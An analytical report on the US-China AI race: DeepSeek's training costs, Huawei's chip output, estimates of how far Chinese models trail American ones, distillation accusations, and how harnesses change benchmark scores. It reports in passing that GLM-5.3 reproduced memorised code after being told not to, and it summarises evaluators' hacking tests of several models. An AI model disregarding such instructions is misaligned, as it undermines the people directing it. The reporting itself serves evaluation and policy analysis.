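Patel and colleagues put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and called the $6 million headline wrong. TechSpot then reported the $1.6 billion as the "true costs" of the model. That was also wrong, because DeepSeek shares the servers with a hedge fund and uses them for years, so their total cost is not the cost of one model. The original mistake was the reverse, treating the cost of the final training run as the cost of the whole company.

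All these figures could be correct at once. The 2,048 chips in DeepSeek's report are about a fifth of the H800s that SemiAnalysis estimated DeepSeek had, and 4% of the whole fleet in that estimate. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the price of 50,000 Hopper chips at around $1 billion, or $20,000 each. At that price, buying the chips used to train V3 would have cost about $41 million, seven times the cost DeepSeek reported for using them for eight weeks.

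Amodei accepted the $6 million figure for V3's final training run but rejected the comparison with American companies. He disclosed that his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, trained 9 to 12 months earlier, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, and he thought it was still the better model. He guessed that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be about a factor of two behind the American models, so he would have expected it to cost about an eighth as much as they had a year earlier. By this reasoning, V3's cost was at best in line with the trend, and he called the fall in Nvidia's shares baffling.

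His fourfold rate also explains much of the gap in a comparison that outlasted the market panic. In September 2025, *LLMs4All*, a survey of language models, still compared V3's $5.6 million with estimates of $50–100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4, a difference of 9 to 18 times. GPT-4 came out 21 months before V3, and at a fourfold fall per year, the cost of training a model like it should have dropped by a factor of 11 in that time.

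Amodei's rebuttal is hard to verify, like the claim it answers, because outsiders cannot check what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost. He also had an interest in the outcome, since he ran a competitor and had just argued publicly for stricter export controls, which V3's low cost seemed to undermine. He conceded that in interviews he had wrongly described the rumoured fleet as 50,000 H100s. The correction matters because selling H100s to China had never been legal, while H800s were legal until October 2023 and H20s were still legal when he wrote.

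Amodei reasoned that if DeepSeek had H100s in China, someone must have smuggled them. Nvidia had already stated that DeepSeek's work complied fully with export controls. In June 2025 American officials told Reuters that DeepSeek had "large volumes" of H100s bought after the controls began, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Nvidia answered that the company had used lawfully acquired H800s. Nvidia wanted to go on selling to China, and the officials worked for the government that enforced the ban, so each side might have said the same thing even if it were false. Neither provided records that would settle the question. Amodei thought that a smuggling trade worth $1 billion could stay hidden but that one worth $10 billion would be hard to hide, so by his estimate a fleet of this size could have been smuggled in secret.

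People also drew opposite conclusions about export controls from the same model. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) takes V3 to show that controls cannot completely stop a country from building models close to the best. It also quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that his problem was the ban on advanced chips rather than money. Amodei thought DeepSeek's mix of chips showed that the controls were working, because without them the company would have bought only H100s. Both views can be right, because controls can slow a rival without stopping it.

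The supplement to DeepSeek's R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, put the cost of training R1 at $294,000. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* explains that this comes on top of the roughly $6 million spent on the underlying model. The run used 512 H800s, so at $2 per chip-hour the cost implies about 12 days of training. In January, Patel and colleagues had suspected that DeepSeek left R1's computing out of its first paper because readers could infer a larger fleet from it. The published figure does not imply a larger fleet, and it agrees better with Amodei's guess that R1 was very cheap to make once V3 existed. But this figure, like the first, came from DeepSeek, and journal reviewers do not normally audit computing logs.

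In the supplement, DeepSeek also acknowledged using A100s, an older chip that the United States had banned from sale to China in 2022, to prepare a smaller prototype. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* adds that Nvidia confirmed delivering the H800s before the restrictions on them took effect. The A100s had a lawful explanation too, since according to SemiAnalysis, High-Flyer had bought 10,000 of them in 2021, before the ban. The admission therefore supports the view that DeepSeek had more chips than V3's report described, but it is not evidence of smuggling. Outside estimates of V3's full cost still ranged from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million.

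The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party later emphasised another explanation for China's cheap models. After an investigation that began in April 2026, they concluded that much of China's apparent progress rested on capabilities extracted from American models through distillation. They also cited state money and subsidised computing. If they are right, American companies paid part of the cost of these models. Beijing denies the accusation, and an analyst quoted in The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* says it is still contested.

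### How many AI chips Huawei makes

DeepSeek trained V3 on American-designed chips. As export controls tightened, China's supply came to depend more on Huawei, which sells AI chips under the name Ascend. In August 2023, Huawei had released a phone with a processor made by SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, using a more advanced process than American officials had expected. The next month, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told Congress that she had no evidence that China could make such chips at scale. Engineers who took the phone apart could confirm that the process worked, but not how many chips SMIC had thrown away for each good one. American analysts had a similar problem in the 1950s, when they could learn little from Soviet missile tests about the number of launchers.

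In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Three months later Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, estimated 805,000 and called the lower number "significantly off the mark". Their estimate included 653,000 of the 910C, then Huawei's best AI chip. According to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, Bloomberg's sources expected Huawei to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That implies a lower 2025 figure of about 300,000.

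Part of the spread comes from yield, the share of dies that work. A die is the piece of silicon that does the computing, and a 910C contains two. Only about one die in five met its targets for Cambricon, another Chinese designer that uses SMIC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026*. Outsiders have to estimate Huawei's yield, and an analyst who assumes 40% instead of 20% will predict twice as many chips from the same factory.

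The yield also changes when the design does. Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has dies of about 400 square millimetres, compared with about 665 for the 910C, and a smaller die is less likely to contain a defect. Suppose defects are spread evenly and 20% of the larger dies work. The corresponding yield for the smaller ones is

$$0.20^{400/665} \approx 38\%$$

About 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies fit on a wafer, and a larger share of them work, so each wafer produces about three times as many good dies. An analyst who knew exactly how many wafers SMIC had processed but missed the redesign could still be wrong about the number of good dies by a factor of about three.

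Stockpiles account for another part of the difference between estimates. Patel and colleagues report that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, in violation of export controls. That is enough for about 1.45 million 910Cs. An estimate of what Chinese factories could produce would exclude these dies, and if Kessler's figure does, it is easier to reconcile with the higher ones. Physical evidence supports this account, since a teardown of a 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies. Stockpiles also make leaked production targets harder to interpret. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* reports that the total of up to 1.6 million dies for 2026, which sources gave Bloomberg, includes inventory and relies on Huawei's own estimates of its yield. Those dies would make at most 800,000 two-die chips,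 so readers who mistake dies for chips will double the output.

By 2025 SemiAnalysis thought memory was the tighter limit. AI chips usually need high-bandwidth memory, which is made by stacking memory dies. China had imported about 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung had shipped 7 million of them in the month between the announcement of a ban in December 2024 and its enforcement. Chinese negotiators later asked Washington to relax its controls on this memory, but did not ask it to relax those on TSMC's services or chipmaking machines. Such a request is fairly good evidence of a shortage, because a government gains little by bargaining for something it has plenty of.

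Patel and colleagues expected the foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. They thought Chinese factories would make only enough memory for 250,000 to 300,000 910C chips in 2026, so Huawei's output would fall sharply unless smuggling continued.

The newest estimates show it nearly doubling instead. UDN's *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, a Taiwanese summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report from July 2026, gives about 1.5 million chips for the year. Epoch AI reached the same figure by adding up Huawei's possible sources of memory.

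| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

SemiAnalysis was nearly right about the supply of Chinese high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch estimates is enough for 240,000 chips. Its chip forecast was too low mainly because Huawei designed a chip, the 950PR, that uses slower memory instead. SemiAnalysis had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR specialises in processing a user's prompt, which needs less memory bandwidth than writing the answer.

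The agreement between Epoch and the *Journal* is weaker support than it looks, because half of Epoch's total comes from a press report of what Huawei planned to ship, and the *Journal*'s sources gave the same number for the Ascend 950. Huawei could also fall short of its plan. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites an estimate that SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend chip, compared with about three at TSMC for similar processes. At that pace, Huawei cannot quickly replace a bad batch.

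Chip counts also exaggerate Huawei's position, because each of its chips is weaker than Nvidia's. Epoch estimates that Huawei's 1.5 million chips have the computing power of 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia's expected output for 2026 equals 23 million H100s. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) puts the difference at roughly 25 times. Even at the extremes of Epoch's range, Huawei's chips would have at most 6% of the computing power of Nvidia's. The estimates for 2025 differed by a factor of four, but none of them would have put Huawei close to Nvidia. They mattered more to the argument over whether export controls were working.

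Kessler's low number suggested that export controls were working, although he warned Congress against taking comfort from it. Either side can use a high number to support its case. People who want Nvidia to sell more to China can argue that Huawei will otherwise take the market. SemiAnalysis, which favours tighter controls, attributed the high output of 2025 to foreign dies and memory, and its low forecast for 2026 to controls that had begun to work. The later figures suggest that forecast was too optimistic about the controls, though Epoch still expects limits on memory and manufacturing equipment to keep Huawei far behind until at least 2030.

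Chinese executives have their own reasons to describe the supply favourably. Liang told investors in 2026 that Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones and that the only remaining problem was capacity, which he expected to ease in about five years. Epoch puts the performance lag at about four years, because the Ascend 950 does roughly half as much arithmetic as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In October 2026, ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026) reported Huawei's Eric Xu as claiming that Ascend chips now outsold Nvidia's in China, though the company admitted data on Nvidia's share were hard to collect. Nvidia's chief executive had already said its share there had dropped to zero, so Xu's claim could be true even if Huawei were making very few chips.

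## How far Chinese models trail American ones: rival estimates

Even an exact count of China's chips would not be enough to determine how good its models are, so analysts also estimate the capability gap directly, usually as the number of months by which the best Chinese model trails the best American one. Estimates based on tests in 2026 ranged from three to eight months. In August, President Trump said that the United States led "by a lot" but gave no number, according to IANS's *US way ahead of China in AI, says Trump* (2026).

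### What the estimates measure

DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes the company's own estimate of its lag from its technical paper. On 1 May, CAISI (2026) estimated a longer lag. CAISI tested a second Chinese model in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) covers both models. The Straits Times article *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports the newest figure, which comes from NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

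| Source | Chinese model | Subject | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4 | Reasoning and agent tasks | 3–6 months |
| CAISI, May | V4 Pro | Five subjects | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Four subjects | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2 | Hacking only | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro | Hacking only | 4–7 months |
| NIST | GLM-5.3 | Hacking only | About 4 months |

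The July figures for CAISI are the time between model release dates. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, released in June, to be about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December, and about as good at hacking as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February.

UK AISI compares open-weight models with closed ones, and the best open-weight models it tested were Chinese. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as models released four months earlier, and V4 Pro about as well as one released five months earlier. In a longer simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. V4 Pro was therefore more than seven months behind on this test, outside the headline range of four to seven months.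 UK AISI gives the simulated attacks less weight because it has only a few of them.

Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, places V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, or five to eight months behind. So the British and American figures for V4 Pro are closer than the two headlines make them seem.

Some comparisons use scores instead of months. MyJoyOnline's *AI superpower ambitions take centre stage as Trump and Xi meet* cites Stanford researchers who found that Anthropic's top model led by 2.7% in March 2026. This lead and the eight-month estimate could describe the same gap. If the best American score rose by a third of a percent each month, a 2.7% lead would take about eight months to build.

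Every lag given in months is the time between two release dates, so it excludes models that either side has built but not released.

### How CAISI turns test scores into months

CAISI uses item response theory, a method that examiners developed to compare students who sat different papers. Each model $i$ has an ability $\theta_i$ and each task $j$ has a difficulty $\delta_j$. The probability that the model solves the task is

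$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI can't observe abilities or difficulties directly, so it estimates them by finding the values that best fit the record of which models solved which tasks. For the V4 Pro report, it used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, giving equal weight to five subjects: hacking, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It put the abilities on a scale where an extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10.

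V4 Pro scored 800 on this scale, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 199 points between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6 multiply the odds by

$$10^{199/400} \approx 3.1$$

If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should solve it about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93% of the time.

A difference of this size can look small in an average score. Suppose V4 Pro's odds of success are 10 on half the tasks in a test and 0.1 on the other half. It will average 50%, while Opus 4.6, with 3.1 times the odds on every task, will average only about 60%.

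To express the gap in months, CAISI looks for the American model with about the same ability. For V4 Pro that was GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. If V4 Pro had matched Opus 4.6, the lag would have been about two months.

The margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points. American models rose from roughly 800 points to 1260 in those eight months, or about 58 points a month, so 28 points is equal to about half a month of progress. Luck in the answers therefore has little effect on the estimated gap. The choice of tests matters more, because the formula gives each model a single ability score, and V4 Pro's results varied a lot from one test to another.

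| Test | Questions public? | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | No | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| PortBench (translating programs between languages) | No | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| CTF-Archive (hacking) | Yes | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | Yes | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Yes | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| FrontierScience (science) | Yes | 74% | 72% | 79% |
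| OTIS-AIME (mathematics) | Yes | 97% | 92% | 100% |

All three models scored at least 94% on the other two mathematics tests, and V4 Pro again scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6. Someone could reasonably conclude that V4 Pro was level with a two-month-old model at mathematics, but not at hacking.

### Objections to the eight months

V4 Pro trailed Opus 4.6 by 16 or 17 points on the two tests whose questions are not public, and by much less on most of the public ones. A Chinese reader might suspect CAISI of writing a test that suits American models, because CAISI built PortBench itself and outsiders cannot inspect the tasks.

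CAISI has a good reason to keep them hidden. Questions and answers posted online can end up in a model's training data, whether or not the developer intends it, and the model can then recall an answer that it could not have worked out. For example, The Straits Times reports that the security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced computer code from memory after being told not to.

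But memorisation may not be the main reason for the pattern. V4 Pro also scored 14 points below Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive, which is public. (CAISI estimated that score from a sample of the tasks.) Several of the public tests are also now too easy to separate good models. One of the mathematics tests has 58 problems, so GPT-5.5's 99% and V4 Pro's 96% are about two problems apart. V4 Pro could have done worse on the private tests than on the public ones because it had seen the public ones, or because the private ones were harder.

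The mix of subjects also affects the result. In May, abstract reasoning had a fifth of the weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only test of it given to V4 Pro. CAISI's overall score for GLM-5.2 in July covered only the other four subjects. The estimated lag fell from eight months to six, but GLM-5.2 scored within about two points of V4 Pro on seven of the eight tests given to both, and was clearly better only at hacking. Such a small improvement is unlikely to match four months of American progress, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, so the change of tests probably accounts for some of the apparent catching up.

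CAISI's price comparison can also be criticized for excluding the American models against which V4 Pro would look cheapest. CAISI removed every American model that did much worse than V4 Pro on public tests or cost much more per token, which left only OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 mini. V4 Pro was cheaper than that model on five of seven tests, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. When UK AISI compared V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, which was about as good at the short hacking tasks, V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. CAISI's comparison is still useful for showing how much a buyer saves over the nearest American substitute, and the filter doesn't affect CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag.

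CAISI also has an interest in the result. The Commerce Department runs it, and when it found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*). The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. According to the article, CAISI's chart shows a widening gap, while an index by the firm Artificial Analysis shows a fairly steady one.

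CAISI also made DeepSeek's claim look bolder than it was. It wrote that, on DeepSeek's data, V4 Pro was about as capable as models two months old, and contrasted this with its own estimate of an eight-month lag. But DeepSeek had acknowledged a lag of three to six months in its paper, so the two estimates differed by as little as two months.

The strongest reply is that outsiders can check much of the work. V4 Pro's weights are public, and so are most of the tests. CAISI says it chose the tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to make sure it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it used a prompt from Z.ai that raised the mathematics scores by 5–10%. It has also published results that an agency trying to belittle China would not want. After finding in 2025 that DeepSeek's models were more expensive than a comparable American one, it reported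 the opposite in 2026.

### The test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. In a November 2025 report, CAISI had judged an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1. Expectations for K3 rose within hours. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) described early scores close to those of the best American models, but warned that first-day benchmarks and demonstrations might exaggerate how well K3 did ordinary work. Moonshot planned to publish the weights on 27 July, so until then outsiders could use the model only through a service.

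The two governments' institutes jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* on 23 July 2026, using two tests. The first was ExploitBench, built by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, which gives a model 41 real flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. The model must turn each flaw into the most powerful attack it can, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage lets an attacker run any program on the victim's machine. The second test was the simulated network attack that UK AISI had used to test GLM-5.2. It has 32 steps, covers about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

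| | Kimi K3 | Best American models |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws taken to the last stage | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete network attacks | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the top two |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the exact ExploitBench scores. K3 did beat GLM-5.2, which scored 24.4% on ExploitBench and reached step 11 on average in the network attack.

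For an attacker who needs full control of a machine, the zero in the second row matters more than the 32.2%. The single complete network attack is harder to interpret, because one success in ten attempts is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from well under 1% to about 44%. If the rate is 10%, someone who makes twenty attempts has an 88% chance of at least one success. But the simulated network had no defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

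K3's apparent lag depends on which American models it is compared with. The institutes compared it with the most capable ones, with the companies' outer safeguards switched off. Earlier that month, in its report on GLM-5.2, CAISI had given ExploitBench scores for two publicly released models, 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 41% for GPT-5.5. K3's score of 32% is not far below those. The two rounds of testing may not be strictly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other.

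The joint test doesn't refute the launch-day results, because it covers only hacking, and a model can be well behind in one subject but near the front in most. The institutes also called their work preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and their estimate of its overall hacking ability is based on ExploitBench alone. The estimates for GLM-5.2 conflict more clearly. Z.ai placed that model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, while CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

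K3's poor result at the last stage soon stopped being representative of Chinese models in general. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August Z.ai announced it would hold back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Publishing the weights was much better evidence of the model's ability than announcing the delay, since a two-week delay is easy to accept and a company wanting attention might announce one anyway.

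Anthropic then tested GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench. The model produced a complete working attack in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, which the company had kept off general sale since April, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. A difference of six in 410 could easily be chance. Anthropic has an interest in raising alarm about open-weight rivals, but it also has a commercial reason not to admit that a free model nearly equals one of its most closely guarded products. The result fits NIST's estimate of about four months, since Mythos Preview was about four months old when GLM-5.3 came out. Irregular's tests suggest a wider gap, since GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical set.

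### Who changed their minds

After V4, the Council on Foreign Relations article argued that Chinese companies were not closing the gap and that it might even be widening. K3 appeared less than three months later. By September, analysts saw it as the clearest sign yet that the gap was narrowing, according to The Standard's *AI looms large ahead of Xi, Trump summit* (2026). The two articles did not necessarily draw on the same people, so the difference may reflect who was quoted as much as a change of mind.

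American officials have both lowered and raised their estimates of the US lead. In 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party put it at about three months, compared with a commonly cited 18, according to HS Today's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, said three to six months that year, according to The Straits Times' *AI rivalry hangs over Trump-Xi talks*. CAISI's estimate of eight months in May 2026 was longer than either. The Straits Times article reported in September that officials usually still said a few months, while people in the industry increasingly called the two countries neck and neck.

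In November the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee concluded that no one could still assume a safe six-month lead in areas such as hacking. They relied on Anthropic's comparison of GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and on NIST's judgment that no open-weight model had been better at hacking. This revision can be traced to particular tests, and it is modest, since it still leaves a lead of four months.

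Trump's position did not visibly change. Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI* reports that after Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, Trump said China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was ahead "by a lot". That phrase could mean four months or two years, so no test result can contradict it. A large lead is a reason to refuse a joint slowdown, but his allies sometimes argue from a smaller one to oppose rules at home. That same month House Speaker Mike Johnson warned that hasty regulation would make the country lose the race to China.

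Both sides of the debate over export controls could also keep their views. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, the White House science director said on 22 July, six days after K3's release, that Moonshot might have trained models on advanced systems it was not authorised to obtain. Only Moonshot's records could settle whether it did. If so, K3 is an argument for enforcing the controls better, but if Moonshot used only chips it could lawfully buy, K3 suggests that the controls do less than their supporters hoped.

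Companies' choices of AI models give some evidence of what they believe. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its main model on one from Moonshot, and that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. A company that relies on a weak model loses customers, so these choices are better evidence than praise. They show that the models are good enough for the price, but not that they match the best models.

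### Distillation and where the capability came from

Even if everyone agreed that the best Chinese model was four months behind, they could still disagree about how it got so close. Many Americans say Chinese developers relied largely on distillation, training their own models on the answers of American ones.

A developer can train its model on a stronger model's replies to a very large number of questions. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* explains that AI companies tolerate the technique for small, less advanced systems, but their terms forbid using it to copy a leading model. The best evidence is private on both sides. American companies have the logs of which accounts asked what, and Chinese companies know what they trained on.

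By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share information to detect distillation of their models. Sharing information with competitors has drawbacks, so it is somewhat better evidence than a public statement that the three believe their own complaints. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, all faced accusations. In July the White House science director said that Moonshot might have run a covert platform to distil American models on a large scale.

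In September the US government accused six Chinese companies of malicious copying, "likely with Chinese government awareness", and the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "baseless". The US government had made a similar accusation in April. Both accusations came shortly before a meeting between Trump and Xi, when officials had a reason to make them even without new evidence.

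The House report of 20 November says that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the answers. It also criticises American data-labelling companies for selling training data to Chinese developers, though buying data is not theft. The report concludes that copying explains much of China's apparent progress. Account logs could show that a company copied answers, but to learn how much the copying improved its model, someone would have to train the model with and without those answers and compare the results.

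The length of the lag also doesn't show whether Chinese labs distilled American models or developed their own independently. Distillation would leave Chinese models some months behind, because a copy has to come after the original, but so would independent development with fewer chips.

A model's pattern of strengths might be more informative. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why K3 did much worse at exploiting flaws than its general reputation implied. The institutes that tested K3 didn't conclude this, but it is plausible. A distilled model learns only from the answers it gets, and the public versions of American models have safeguards that block much hacking work, so a distilled model could be strong in general but weak at hacking.

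GLM-5.3 fits this account less well. It was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at writing complete attacks, and Z.ai had little opportunity to copy from that model directly because Anthropic never put it on general sale. Z.ai could have learned from other American models then on sale, though their safeguards should have made that harder. Most likely, distillation explains part of the progress and Chinese developers did much of the rest themselves, but nobody outside the companies can say how much each contributed.

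Each version of the story fits what its supporters already believed. If the Chinese models are mostly copies, American developers can keep telling investors that their research is hard to reproduce. Supporters of export controls can still argue that the controls work, since a shortage of chips forced Chinese companies to copy. If the accusation of copying is baseless, as Beijing maintains, China's engineers have nearly caught up despite the controls. That version also fits the suspicion that American talk of restraint is a trap to slow China down. Jonathan Czin of the Brookings Institution describes this suspicion in The Standard as deeply ingrained in Beijing.

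If copying accounts for most of the progress, as the House committees say, the gap should widen once American companies get better at blocking it, and new Chinese models should improve mainly in subjects where a publicly available American model already does well. If the companies block most of the copying and the gap still stays near four months, the committees' explanation will look much weaker.

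## Developers' benchmark scores and the evaluators who re-run them

The same model can get very different test scores depending on who runs the test and how, but estimates of how far China trails treat each model's score as known. Two results for OpenAI's o3 differed by a factor of 2.5, two for GPT-6 Astra by 1.6, and two for GPT-5.6 Sol by more than 20. Outside evaluators tested all three models, and most of the reasons for the differences are public.

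### o3 and the FrontierMath problems

FrontierMath is a benchmark of advanced mathematics problems that Epoch AI developed with more than 60 mathematicians. Its main set has 300 problems, each of which can take an expert hours or days, according to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026). On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new reasoning model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%. After OpenAI released o3 the following April, Epoch tested it and got a score of about 10%, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports.

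OpenAI's and Epoch's scores are for different models. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs its own benchmarks, had tested the December version of o3, and OpenAI confirmed to the foundation that the public o3 was a different model that could not use as much computing power per question. Epoch also used 290 problems, while OpenAI had used 180, and Epoch suspected that OpenAI had a more powerful harness.

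The change in problems cannot explain the whole drop. A score of 25.2% on 180 problems is about 45 correct answers. If Epoch's 290 problems included all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and none of the new ones would still have scored 15.5%. The rest of the drop must come from the model, the computing power or the harness.

BusinessGhana points out that the figures OpenAI published in December included a lower score that matched Epoch's. But in its marketing, the company used a higher score from a system that customers never got.

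Readers in December also learned that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI had signed an agreement not to reveal this until the o3 announcement. Epoch acknowledged in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that it had not been clear enough. OpenAI had commissioned the 300 problems, owned them, and could see the questions and solutions for all but a holdout set. Although Epoch calls its 290 problems private, OpenAI had access to many of them.

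A second test on the same problems, even one run by an independent organisation, will not do much to reassure someone who suspects OpenAI of training on the answers. Only a test on the holdout set could settle whether OpenAI did so. Still, a model that had memorised the solutions should have scored far above 10%, so Epoch's result is some evidence that the released o3 had not memorised them.

FrontierMath scores have since risen far above 25%. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, successive versions of its launch page listed scores between 78% and 87.8% for a competing model, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

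### Two scores for Astra on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple turn-based games that come without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, and the score depends on how few moves it needs compared with people. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and found that humans could solve every game.

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the standard harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol then had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and a few brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the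 dropped moves with a summary, a technique called compaction. On the public games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote a sixth as much text.

When OpenAI launched Astra in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways on unpublished games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results, and the table shows them for four of the six reasoning settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | With OpenAI's context management |
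|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 98.6%, for $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, for $40,705 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, for $38,166 | 98.0%, for $21,298 |
| None | 35.2%, for $49,791 | 96.7%, for $23,457 |

ARC Prize gives every model the same bare interface, so Astra's 62.7% score is evidence of how it compares with other models. The 99.9% score is evidence of what a customer can get from Astra on such games with OpenAI's own software. It is also better evidence of whether Astra can play them at all, because the bare interface elicits less of its ability.

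Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, and The Next Web admits that its own launch coverage did too. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement. The other 37 points came from changing the harness.

A near-perfect score with a specialised harness is poor evidence that one model is better than another. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on the standard harness, but Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, reports 99.95% for the same model with its own harness. This is a vendor's claim about its own product, though The Next Web reports that Nvidia also built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. If the weaker model can also score this high with a specialised harness, a near-perfect score from Astra is about as likely whether or not Astra is the stronger model.

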